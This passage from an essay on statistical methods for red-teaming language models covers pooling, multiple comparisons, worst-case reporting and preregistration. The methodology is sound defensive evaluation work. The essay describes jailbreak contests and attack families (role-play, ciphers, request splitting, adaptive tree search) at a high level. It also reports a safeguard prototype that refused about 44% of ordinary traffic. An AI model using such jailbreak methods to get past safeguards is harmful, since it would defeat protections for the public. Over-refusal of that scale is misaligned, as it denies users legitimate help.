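Analysts usually estimate the spread from the same data, by checking how much more the categories vary than chance would explain. For the rises in the MLCommons run, under the clustering assumptions above, it comes to about 4.3 points:

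| Harm category | Published rise (points) | Partially pooled rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Hate | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Sexual content | −2.6 | 2.1 |

After pooling, the apparent fall for sexual content becomes a small rise. If answers to the same prompt were more strongly correlated, the categories might vary no more than expected by chance. The estimated spread between categories would then be zero, and every category would get the same pooled rise. An analyst therefore has to account for this correlation before pooling.

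### Tools for AI evaluation

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting these models, including to evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The software uses Bayesian statistics, which start with a stated range of plausible values and update it with the data. According to the paper, users don't need a separate correction for multiple comparisons because one model estimates everything at once.

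That claim holds only if the model pools the things being compared. A single model that estimates 11 categories separately will produce much the same chance extremes as 11 separate analyses. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest inferring a difference when two intervals do not overlap and equivalence when they overlap fully. The first rule can miss real differences, and the second could lead readers to treat two categories as equal merely because both have wide intervals. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself.

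In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) used one Bayesian model to analyse harm category, language and target model together. They sent 363 scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images, to four target models, and 18 annotators gave 52,272 ratings. The 95% interval for every difference between the three harm categories (illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour) included zero, overall and in each language. The categories may still differ in vulnerability, because the odds of success for illegal activities could be anywhere from 56% lower to 16% higher than for disinformation.

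Individual prompts varied much more. If a typical prompt succeeded 20% of the time, one that was a standard deviation easier would succeed 59% of the time and one that was a standard deviation harder would succeed 4% of the time. In a study like this, adding prompts therefore improves estimates for harm categories more than adding ratings of the same answers does.

The model by Ford and colleagues pools prompts and annotators but estimates each harm category separately, with only very weak limits on the size of each category's effect. This is reasonable with three categories, which are too few to show much about how widely rates vary, but it means the model offers almost no protection against multiple comparisons. Eight of the 21 comparisons between attack techniques had intervals that excluded an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. One of the eight, role-play against adding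 noise, barely excluded it, with an interval from 1.02 to 4.04. If all the techniques worked equally well, about one of the 21 intervals would still exclude 1 by chance. The model also has no term for the individual answer, although nine people rated each one, so its intervals for differences between target models are probably too narrow.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related class of statistical models but leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. It distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Two AI models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the guidance, these statistical models often give narrower intervals than simpler methods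 but rely on more assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, a breakdown missing from the published MLCommons table. NIST's examples come from 22 AI models on three ability tests, so the guidance does not show how well the approach works on red-team data.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* supports the approach with comparisons on question-answering and agent benchmarks. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data could produce false differences between AI models, and hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on the agent benchmark. Hierarchical models remain rare in AI evaluation. The developers of evalstats, a statistics package described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), chose conventional methods, though they agree that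 Bayesian ones have advantages in small studies.

### Can pooling hide a real weakness?

Partial pooling can understate the result a safety team most needs to see. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of weapons requests and 10% of requests in each of nine other categories, so the overall rate is 15% and the between-category spread is about 16 points. If the team tests ten weapons prompts and six succeed, the partially pooled estimate for weapons is 45%. Weapons is still the worst category by far, but the estimate is well below the true 60%. With 30 successes in 50 prompts, the estimate would be 56%.

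The error is much worse if the team assumes too small a spread. If it had used a spread of 5 points, based on earlier tests in which all categories looked alike, six successes in ten would give a pooled estimate of 22%, and the team could mistake the weakness for noise.

Printing the raw result beside the pooled one is a simple safeguard. The exact 95% interval for 6 out of 10 is 26% to 88%, entirely above the overall rate. A team can also use a statistical model that allows for occasional extreme categories and pulls them less toward the overall rate. Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the team had no reason to expect any particular category to differ from the rest. If a developer has added safeguards for biology, for example, the team should account for that in the statistical model or leave biology out of the pool.

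### Which method for which purpose?

A team deciding what to retest can tolerate more false alarms than one making a public claim. At a false discovery rate of 20%, seven of the ten categories listed above pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, one more than pass the uncorrected threshold. On average, at most a fifth of the categories selected this way would be false alarms.

| Purpose | Suitable method |
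|---|---|
| Choosing categories to retest | No correction, or Benjamini–Hochberg at a loose rate such as 20% |
| Publishing a list of categories that differ | Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% |
| Claiming that particular categories differ | Holm, or a fixed order written down in advance |
| Comparing many similar models or attacks | A permutation method |
| Naming the worst category or best attack | Rank intervals |
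| Estimating the rate in each category | Partial pooling, with the raw rates alongside |

The same team may need more than one of these approaches. It could retest all seven categories on new prompts, apply Holm's method to the seven new p-values, and claim a difference only for the categories that are still significant after the correction.

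## Is it wrong to report only the worst category?

Partial pooling moves a bad category's rate towards the average, and a security engineer might object that the average is irrelevant because an attacker looks for the weakest point. If a model refuses harmful requests in nine categories but reliably explains how to make a nerve agent in the tenth, the nine refusals protect nobody from the nerve agent. One reproducible failure proves that the flaw exists, whatever happened on the other prompts. Attackers don't pick a type of harm at random, so the average over categories doesn't give their chance of success.

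There is some evidence that attackers behave this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to break safeguards that Anthropic had built around a model. The most successful entrants mostly got around the scoring rules rather than the safeguards, by drawing out very long answers or rewording the questions until they looked harmless. The researchers concluded that "attackers tend to target a system's weakest component".

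The argument for reporting only the worst result works better for attacks than for harm categories. An attacker can drop role-play and try an invented code if that works better. But someone who wants ransomware gains nothing from learning that the model is more likely to produce song lyrics. The most useful worst-case figure is therefore the success rate of the most successful attack for each harm that matters. A defender who sees only the worst category learns nothing about the second worst, where the model may be nearly as vulnerable and the harm more serious.

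### What one success can prove

"This model can be made to write ransomware" is an existence claim, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If a team tries 10,000 prompts and one produces working ransomware, the claim is true no matter how many attempts failed first. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming as an "existence proof" and direct their criticism at attack success rates that people might compare.

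A claim that a flaw exists still needs a correct verdict. In the five-judge study described earlier, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) made 46,956 attempts on Anthropic's Fable 5 with fixed disguises such as encodings and ciphers. The judges confirmed 17 successes. If they had wrongly counted one safe answer in every 3,000 as a success, they would have confirmed about 16 even if every attempt had failed. With so many attempts, a person should read the answer and run the prompt again before announcing a flaw.

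A rate claim such as "This attack works on 90% of fraud requests" depends on which prompts the team used and how many tries it allowed. A comparative claim such as "Fraud is the weakest category" also depends on how precisely the team measured every other category. If the team chose fraud after seeing its high rate, both claims need to be adjusted for multiple comparisons.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) tested 14 categories with only five questions in each. Averaged over all models and attacks, questions about government decisions had the highest success rate, at 61% (95% interval 51% to 71%), and questions about health had the lowest, at 17.5% (9% to 26%). That gap is statistically significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 91 pairs of categories. But a category at 50%, with an interval of average width, would not differ significantly from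 government decisions. The data therefore support the claim that models are much weaker on government decisions than on health better than the claim that government decisions are their weakest category. The paper also warns that its middle ranks are noisy.

A category can also come first every time by a small margin. In *Cooking Up Risks* (2026), a test of food-safety advice, questions about temperature control had the highest average attack success rate (29.75%) and ranked first on all twelve models. If the five categories were equally weak and the models independent, the chance of one category ranking first on all twelve would be about 1 in 50 million. But the models presumably all faced the same questions, so a few easy ones about temperature could have put that category first everywhere. The standard deviation across the five categories was only 1.96 points, so the other four averaged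 at most about five points less. "Most consistently vulnerable", the paper's phrase, is accurate for these questions, but a developer who fixed only temperature control would leave most of the problem in place.

### Retesting the worst category

The winner's curse applies even when one category really is worse than the others. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of fraud requests and 40% of requests in each of nine other categories, and a team tests 20 prompts per category. These are averages over many such runs:

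| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Highest measured rate | 63.5% |
| True rate of the category with the highest measured rate | 52% |
| Rate for that category on fresh prompts | 52% |

Fraud has the highest measured rate in only about 61% of runs, with ties broken at random. In the rest, another category ranks highest by chance, and its true rate is 40%. The measured rate therefore overstates the chosen category's true rate by about 11 points.

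It also overstates the true maximum of 60%, though by less. A lucky high result in any category can raise the observed maximum, but an unlucky low result in the worst category lowers it less because another category then has the highest result. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves a similar overstatement for measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, such as the largest gap between any two.

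Retesting on fresh prompts removes the bias, because luck in the first round has no effect on the second. Say the team measures 13 successes in 20 for fraud, then writes 100 new fraud prompts and gets 51 successes. It should report 51% (95% interval 41% to 61%), not the first-round rate of 65%. Combining the rounds would bring back part of the bias. In the example above, the combined rate would average 54% instead of 52%.

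The new prompts have to come from the same process as the old ones. Writers who know that fraud did badly may unintentionally write easier fraud prompts, so it helps if they don't know why they are writing more. A retest of fraud alone supports only a claim about fraud's failure rate. To say that fraud is the weakest category, the team also has to retest the categories with the closest results.

Retesting matters less when one category is far ahead. Franco divided the harmful requests into 55 subcategories, and the highest rate anywhere was 45.6%, for psychological manipulation on the newer model, Fable 5.1, whose overall rate was 8.19%. The smallest subcategory had 28 requests. If all 55 were that small and had a true rate of 8.19%, at least one would show a rate above one third by chance in well under 1% of studies, even if both attacks always gave the same result on a request. The 45.6%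 figure may still somewhat overstate the true rate, but the weakness is almost certainly real.

### When the average misleads

Reporting only an average has its own problems, besides hiding the worst category. It can even reverse a comparison between models. Suppose two teams each send 400 attacked prompts to a model:

| Harm category | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 15 of 300 (5%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
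| Fraud | 40 of 100 (40%) | 105 of 300 (35%) |
| All prompts | 55 of 400 (14%) | 109 of 400 (27%) |

Model B has the lower rate in both categories but looks twice as bad overall, because fraud, where both models are weak, made up three quarters of its prompts and only a quarter of model A's.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within subgroups. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, trace it to an overlooked variable that is unevenly spread between the groups. In the kidney-stone data that *Causal Confirmation Measures* reanalyses, one treatment succeeded in 78% of patients and another in 83%, but the first did better on both small and large stones. Doctors had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* gives a simplified version of an admissions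 case at Berkeley. Both of the university's faculties admit women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admits 84% of men and 78% of women because more of the women apply to the faculty that rejects most people.

The solution is to apply the same mix to both groups. For the kidney stones, this puts the first treatment ahead overall. If weapons and fraud each count for half, model A's rate is 22.5% and model B's is 19.5%. Model B is safer on any shared mix because it is safer in each category. The 27% can't be compared with the 14%, but it correctly describes model B's test and might be a useful forecast if most of B's attackers want help with fraud.

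Franco avoided a similar mistake by comparing Fable 5.1 with an older model, Opus 4.8, on the attack families that both faced. Opus 4.8 faced four families, and 70% of the 66,954 attempts against it used the fixed disguises, which almost never worked. Fable 5.1 faced only two: one-shot persuasion and a tree search, in which an attacker model tries many branching revisions of a prompt. Pooling every attempt would give success rates of 2.0% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, a fourfold difference. On the two shared families, the rates were 5.8% and 8.2%.

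The mix is harder to control when attackers choose their own methods. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) analyses a game in which players try to trick language models into revealing a password. An attack that players use mainly on the hardest levels will have a low success rate even if it is the best available. The paper therefore estimates how often each type of attack would succeed against the same mix of models and levels. This adjustment can't make up for missing data where a type of attack never appears at a level, as happens with some types.

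### Weighting harms by severity

Using the same mix of harm categories for every model makes a comparison fair, but someone still has to decide how much each harm counts. A plain average over prompts leaves that decision to whoever assembled the prompts. *Safety Paradox* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to sort the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The model classified 57% as illegal activity, 3% as physical harm and 1.5% as privacy violations, so illegal activity has 37 times the weight of privacy in a plain average. Giving each category equal weight is no more neutral, because splitting a category in two would then double its influence.

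A severity-weighted rate makes the choice explicit:

weighted rate = sum of (weight × category rate) ÷ sum of weights

The case for it is strong. Instructions for a weapon could kill thousands of people and an insulting poem could not, so counting them equally makes little sense. The difficulty is that reasonable weights can disagree about which model is safer. On the attacks that both models faced, Franco counted 902 successes against Opus 4.8 and 1,282 against Fable 5.1, out of the same number of attempts. But in child safety and cybersecurity together, Opus 4.8 had 295 and Fable 5.1 had 92:

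| Weight on child safety and cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as other harms | 902 | 1,282 |
| Double | 1,197 | 1,374 |
| Triple | 1,492 | 1,466 |

The order reverses if child safety gets triple weight. Many people would think that weight too low, while others could fairly object that it is too high because the other categories include self-harm and human trafficking. Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the category rates can choose which model comes out ahead. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may have raised Fable 5.1's numbers.

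A developer knows its users best but benefits from severity weights that favour its model. Outside raters don't have that incentive, but they may disagree with one another. Ford and colleagues had people rate answers on five levels, from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". They counted any answer above the lowest level as a successful attack, so a mildly harmful answer raised the attack success rate as much as an extremely harmful one. In a separate analysis, they kept all five levels and allowed for differences by raters' language, age and gender. If those differences are large, severity weights will depend on who rates the answers.

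No group has an obvious right to choose weights for everyone, so it is safer to publish the rate for each category and let readers apply their own weights. A team that also wants a single weighted figure can show whether its conclusion holds under other plausible weights. OpenAI partly avoids the problem in its tests of GPT-6 Astra by reporting moderate and severe violence separately.

Severity can also justify reporting only one category, if the category was chosen for the threat it poses rather than for its result. OpenAI considers cyber attacks a critical risk for Astra, and its description of Astra's safeguards quotes only the cyber jailbreak test, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor refused 59%. Cyber was Astra's lowest score and smallest improvement among the five categories in that set of tests, so choosing it did not make Astra look better than the other categories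 would have.

### Worst cases defined in advance

A team can also set out to measure the worst case, by specifying before the test what counts as a break and how hard the attackers may try. Tests for universal jailbreaks do this. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably draws detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of queries in one domain. They worry about these most because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need correct help at many steps and could not spot the errors. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a good answer at each of ten steps, they would get good answers at all ten only 0.6% of the time.

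The contest had an estimated 183 active participants, who spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Prizes went up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Success varied greatly by question: four reports answered the hardest one and more than 30 answered the easiest. Someone who reported a single question could have made the safeguards look strong or weak, but the contest's main result covered the whole set. (The safeguards were a prototype that also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.)

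The aim is to find out what the best attacker can achieve, so picking the best of 113 reports does not inflate this result the way picking the worst category does. A search that stops too early will understate what that attacker can achieve. A report might still succeed partly by luck, because models and automated graders vary between runs, so a winning attack needs a rerun.

The result therefore depends on how hard people looked. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later safeguards with eight questions. For one version, contest participants found no single jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight, but experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

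Rare failures also make systems hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions. Participants found one such attack in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on an older one. The final system's rate is almost four times lower, but if the two systems were equally strong, it would still have at most one of the 14 high-risk attacks about 15% of the time by chance.

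Breaking through the safeguards may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues used a set of difficult science questions to test two attacks that split up and disguised requests. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. When OpenAI rates a jailbreak's severity, it checks first how much forbidden help the jailbreak unlocks and then how much capability the model loses.

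Another worst-case measure counts a defence as successful only if it holds in every one of a set number of attempts. OpenAI reports a "worst-case defender success rate" for Astra, which is how often the model avoids unsafe help in all n attempts by attackers who adapt over a conversation. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, reports the reverse, how often at least one attempt succeeds, for instructions hidden in material the model reads. For 15 attempts, it estimated this rate at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor. Because the measure includes the number of attempts, readers know which worst case it describes.

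Testing a large number of attempts per request takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) examines how to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. A request with no successes in 100 attempts may still be unsafe. If an attack has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, it will probably fail all 100 times, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

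## What can a red team fix in advance?

A worst-case test works best when the red team decides beforehand what counts as a break, and the team can settle most of its other choices then too. It can preregister these choices by filing a dated plan before collecting data. Readers can then compare the plan with the final report and see which harm categories, models or prompt variants the team added, dropped or changed, though a plan can't guarantee correct results.

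### A plan for one attack on three models

Suppose a team wants to test a role-play attack on three models. Its plan could look like this:

| Item | Entry in the imagined plan |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Averaged over the three models, the attack raises the share of harmful answers by more than 5 points |
| Target models | A, B and C, each by exact version, with access dates, system prompt and randomness setting |
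| Prompt set | 400 base prompts that nobody has yet sent to a model, 100 per harm category |
| Category labels | Fraud, hate, self-harm and weapons; two people label each prompt before the run and a third settles disagreements |
| Variant and budget | One role-play template, word for word; one answer per prompt without the attack and one with it |
| Judge | One exact model version with fixed instructions; people also label 240 answers per category to correct its errors |
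| Exclusions | Refusals and blocked requests count as safe; after a technical error, one retry, then drop that pair of answers and report the number dropped |
| Stopping | After all 2,400 answers, with no look at the verdicts before then; if a provider withdraws a model, report the other two |
| Category comparisons | A larger rise for weapons, and a smaller rise for self-harm, than for the other three categories together |
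| Analysis | One rise per prompt, averaged over the models; test the main claim, then the two comparisons with Holm's method; label everything else exploratory |

The two predictions come from the MLCommons run, where the rate rose far more for weapons than for self-harm. If self-harm has the largest rise, the team can still report that result, but only as an exploratory finding.

Testing only two category comparisons makes a real difference easier to detect. If the rises for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 35 points and the judge makes no errors, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a category difference of about 12 points. If it spread the same 400 prompts over 11 categories and tested all 55 pairs with a Bonferroni correction, the difference would have to be about 34 points for the team to have the same chance of detecting it. The average rise over all prompts has a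 margin of error of 3.4 points, so the main claim needs a measured rise of at least 8.4 points.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template with many of the same items. Researchers using it give exact model versions, because providers can change a model without renaming it. They copy prompts word for word, because small changes in wording can alter the answers. They also state how they will treat refused or garbled answers, since a team could otherwise pick whichever treatment gives the better result.

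A red team needs to try out its judge before setting a standard for it. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes two preregistered studies that never reached their main question because their language-model judges failed the planned consistency standards. Repeated rankings of the same solutions correlated at 0.40, against a required 0.90. Identical requests sent the next day agreed at 0.78, against a required 0.99. A pilot with about 2% of the requests would have shown that the judges could not meet either standard. The solutions were often nearly tied, so yes-or-no verdicts on jailbreaks may be more stable.

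### Exploration and locked confirmation

The main objection to such a plan is that skilled attackers adapt. They drop tactics that fail and invent new ones, which nobody can list in advance. A red team that ran only scripted attacks would miss weaknesses that a real attacker would find.

The team can split the work into an exploration stage and a confirmation stage. During exploration, attackers try whatever they like and keep a log. The team then chooses an attack, fixes its design, files the plan and runs the confirmation stage on unseen prompts. The attack success rate comes only from the confirmation stage, but the report still includes anything alarming from exploration as proof that a flaw exists.

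The unseen prompts matter because the setting that did best in exploration will tend to do worse on fresh prompts, an effect known as the winner's curse. The team should write all the prompts before exploration starts and set some aside at random, because prompts written afterwards might suit the chosen attack.

A team can also run a locked confirmation on an adaptive attack if it fixes the procedure instead of the wording. For PAIR, the team would fix the model that revises the prompt, its template, the number of rounds and the stopping rule. For human attackers, it could fix the number of people, their hours and the definition of success. Vaccaro's template also allows "if-then" rules, such as switching to harder test items if a pilot shows that the first ones are too easy.

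The judge that guides an adaptive attack should not also score it. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3 30B both judged PAIR's attempts during the attack and gave the final verdicts in the table shown earlier. An attack that keeps revising until a judge counts one as a success will tend to select attempts that the judge has misjudged, and a second judge is less likely to make the same mistakes.

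A locked confirmation measures one attack as it stood when the team froze it. Attackers with another month might do better, so a low success rate does not set an upper limit on the danger.

### How MLCommons chose its attack settings

MLCommons separated exploration from scoring for its prompts, but not completely for its models. The team picked the most successful settings on three development models (Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 7B). Its rules barred any model used to create or tune the attacks from being a target, because the attacks would work unusually well against that model. After the run, the team discovered that Qwen 2.5 7B was one of the eight targets. One of the 11 attacks had also used Qwen to generate its prompts.

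Maple and colleagues kept the model in the results, disclosed the overlap and calculated how much that one attack could matter. Let R be Qwen's overall rate of harmful answers under attack, and suppose each attack supplied an eleventh of the answers. The affected attack can have succeeded at most 100% of the time, so the rate for the other ten is at least (11R − 1) ÷ 10. Removing the affected attack can therefore lower Qwen's rate by at most:

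R − (11R − 1) ÷ 10 = (1 − R) ÷ 10

If R were 40%, for example, the rate could fall by at most 6 points, to 34%. Maple and colleagues report that the largest possible fall would not change the model's grade.

This disclosure is useful because readers can check the calculation themselves. But the limit covers only the attack that used Qwen to generate prompts. The team had also used Qwen to choose settings for the other attacks, which could have raised Qwen's rate on all of them, and the calculation puts no limit on that effect. Maple and colleagues warn that Qwen's measured rise may be too high. The warning also applies to the comparison by size, since Qwen was one of only three smaller models.

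If the team had filed a list of development models next to the list of targets, someone could have spotted the overlap before the run. MLCommons plans such a check for its next version, which will match models by their underlying weights because one model can appear under several names.

The team used a stricter procedure to choose target models. It ranked eligible open models by downloads over the previous month and worked down the list, taking at most one model per company in each size class. This gave ten models, but the team couldn't finish testing two of them because the hosting company changed its catalogue. A rule based on downloads leaves little room to choose models for their results, though the chosen models may not represent all the models people use.

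### When a team can run the test first

Preregistration works well in medicine partly because nobody can know how patients will respond before they enrol. But a red team can query a model as soon as it is available. The team could collect all 2,400 answers the imagined plan calls for, look at the results, change the categories and only then file the plan.

The economist John Horton and colleagues questioned the value of preregistration, writing that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that cheap, fast experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can search through so many versions of a study. To illustrate, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Depending on the version, a researcher could report that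 language models show the human bias, no bias or the reverse.

Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before filing. This helps honest teams explain their work, but it doesn't stop a dishonest team from leaving out its failures.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stronger safeguard. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.) Researchers develop their method on current models, then file it with a list of eligible model families and a rule for choosing among new releases. They run the final test on the first eligible model released after filing, so nobody outside the company that makes the model can have tuned the method to it.

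The team tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, language models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, the models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and had to choose the day with fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The team ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to choose the later day at least 53% of the time.

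On the next model released, 17 of 23 hacks failed for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 failed for the diaries (73%). The team also followed its own advice and filed a plan on March 25, 2026. Grok 4.20 came out six days later, and six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed on it.

The diary result needs cautious interpretation because the 53% cutoff is so low that a model guessing at random would pass it 31% of the time. In the published results, 24% of all usable combinations passed, and 27% of those that had passed on one model passed again on the next. Searching for a combination that worked on the old model therefore gave almost no advantage on the new one, which is what the proposal is meant to achieve. But at the usual 0.05 threshold, which requires 59%, only two of the 184 usable results would count as hacks, too few to show how well the proposal blocks strong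 hacks.

The safeguard adds little delay. Someone who filed a plan on a random day during the period studied would have waited a median of about ten days for an eligible model. In a simulation that added real differences to the diary data, testing the next model detected them about as often as retesting the same model.

To support a general claim about an attack, a red team could file its template and prompts now and test them on the next three model releases. This approach is less useful to a developer that has to decide whether to release a model it has already been testing for months. A low success rate on a new model would not show that the model is safe, because attackers would adapt the attack to it.

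### The debate in language research

Researchers in natural language processing have argued over whether preregistration suits their work. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued for it in *Preregistering NLP Research*, after finding that only four papers in the field's main archive mentioned it. They proposed lists of questions for researchers to answer before a study, including what kinds of error they expect to find. They also recommended registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. This would let a red team publish a careful test of an attack that failed.

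Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with an imagined dialogue that gives more space to the objections. One objection is that researchers can explore a dataset first and register only the hypothesis that worked. Requiring registration before data collection would prevent this, but would allow only one preregistered study per dataset. Another is that researchers who have publicly predicted a result may try harder to find it, so preregistration could increase p-hacking. Søgaard and colleagues recommend preregistration only for research where mistakes have serious consequences, and would let researchers relabel a study as exploratory.

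The objection about datasets is weaker for red teams, which can write new prompts. Søgaard and colleagues also point out that one success can show that a method works in some setting, but showing that it never works would require testing every setting. The same is true of jailbreaks, so a failed confirmation is evidence against the attack tested but little evidence against others.

Their test, which considers the consequences of a mistake, seems sensible for red teaming too. A company that relies on a result to release a model should file a plan, because a mistake could expose many people to harm. A small group trying out a new attack could reasonably skip the plan and call the work exploratory.

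### When the run departs from the plan

Several AI studies from 2026 show that teams often change their plans, and that a public record helps readers judge the changes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 categories. They made the forecasts by having the new model answer messages from real past conversations. They predicted that this method would be more accurate than either assuming no change from the previous model or forecasting from OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

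The team filed its forecasts on March 6, before the model's release, and replaced them on April 20 after improving the method. It reports that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After looking, the team found two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts. One error, a rate typed as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, had favoured the new method.

The data did not support the first prediction (p = 0.66 after the corrections). For the second, the p-value was 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues write that this last result should not count as confirmatory, although it is below 0.05. Without the record, a reader would have seen only a significant result. Readers still have to trust the record, because OpenAI held the outcome data and outsiders can't verify when anyone first looked at it.

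*IatroBench* (2026), a test of what language models leave out of medical answers, lists each hypothesis with its registered test, the test as run and the deviation. For instance, the team planned to use no system prompt but used a generic one. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the researchers did not run the statistical tests they had registered for the second phase, and they call those results purely descriptive.

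*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) used a strict rule under which any recorded deviation made every claim "descriptive only". The rule is easy to check, but it gives a team a reason not to record trivial changes. A red team could instead list the deviations that would matter, such as a new judge or different category labels, and downgrade only the claims they affect.

Before testing begins, red teams could also write the sentence they would publish under each possible verdict. The researchers did this in *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), where the verdict turned out to be "not supported". This would give a red team less freedom to choose a flattering summary later. For the imagined test, one sentence might be "We found no clear evidence that the attack raises the rate more for weapons than for other harms."

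### Committing to secret prompts

A red team can't post 400 harmful prompts and a working attack on a public website, but it can commit to them without revealing them:

1. Publish the parts of the plan that are safe to share, including the main claim, the category names, the number of prompts and the analysis.
2. Put the prompts, labels and attack in one file, add a long random string, and calculate the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The random string stops outsiders from using the hash to confirm a guess about the contents.
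3. Publish the hash with a time stamp from an outside service.
4. Deposit the file with an outside body, such as an auditor or a government institute, which can later check that the team used those prompts.

The time stamp has to come from outside the team because a team can alter its own records. *LuthorSQL* (2026), which describes a system that turns questions into database queries, hashed its plans but relied on times from its own files. For one experiment, the plan and the results first appeared in those files together, so the files don't show which came first. The team intends to use an outside registry in future.

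A team can still file time-stamped hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the one that worked. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) treats this and backdating as the two main attacks on such systems. Its proposed system records each commitment on several independent servers, then uses a public source of random numbers to decide which items to sample, so the owner can't steer the choice towards its best items. For hazardous prompts, the sample could go to an approved reviewer. An outside body could also publish the number of plans each team has filed, which would make unreported ones easier to notice.

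MLCommons keeps its prompts, answers and scoring records for authorised auditors, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. These records let auditors check what the team did, but records kept after a run do not show what the team had planned.

Even a reliable time stamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, and the team could already have tried the prompts on the target models before then. To rule that out, the team can submit the file before the models come out, or the outside body can write the confirmation prompts itself and release them only when the run begins.

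## What should an honest summary of attack results show?

A filed plan helps only readers who compare it with the report, and most people read only the summary. The summary therefore has to show every harm category, model and prompt variant the team tested, in a form that is hard to misread. Medical journals present subgroup results in a forest plot, a chart that also suits attack results.

### How to read a forest plot

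A forest plot has one row per subgroup. A square marks the estimated effect, and a horizontal line through it shows the confidence interval. The area of the square is proportional to the amount of information in the row, usually 1 ÷ standard error². This keeps the least certain rows from standing out most because of their long lines. A diamond at the bottom shows the overall result, with its centre at the estimate and its side corners at the ends of the interval. A solid vertical reference line marks no effect, which is 0 for a difference in rates and 1 for a ratio. A well-designed plot also has a dashed vertical line through the centre of the diamond.

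The dashed line shows what to expect if the treatment works equally well for everyone, so it is better to check whether a row lies further from that line than chance would explain. An interval that crosses the solid line doesn't prove that the treatment failed in that subgroup, since the subgroup may simply be too small to give a precise estimate.

Counting line crossings can also hide harm. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* (Schandelmaier, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the lung cancer drug afatinib. Among patients with one mutation, the death rate was 41% lower with afatinib (95% interval 23% to 55% lower). Among patients with another, it was 25% higher (8% lower to 71% higher). The second interval crosses the solid line, and the trial team reported an "absence of effect". But the drug may have shortened those patients'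 lives, and an interaction test gave a p-value of 0.0003 for the difference between the two groups.

### The MLCommons run as a forest plot

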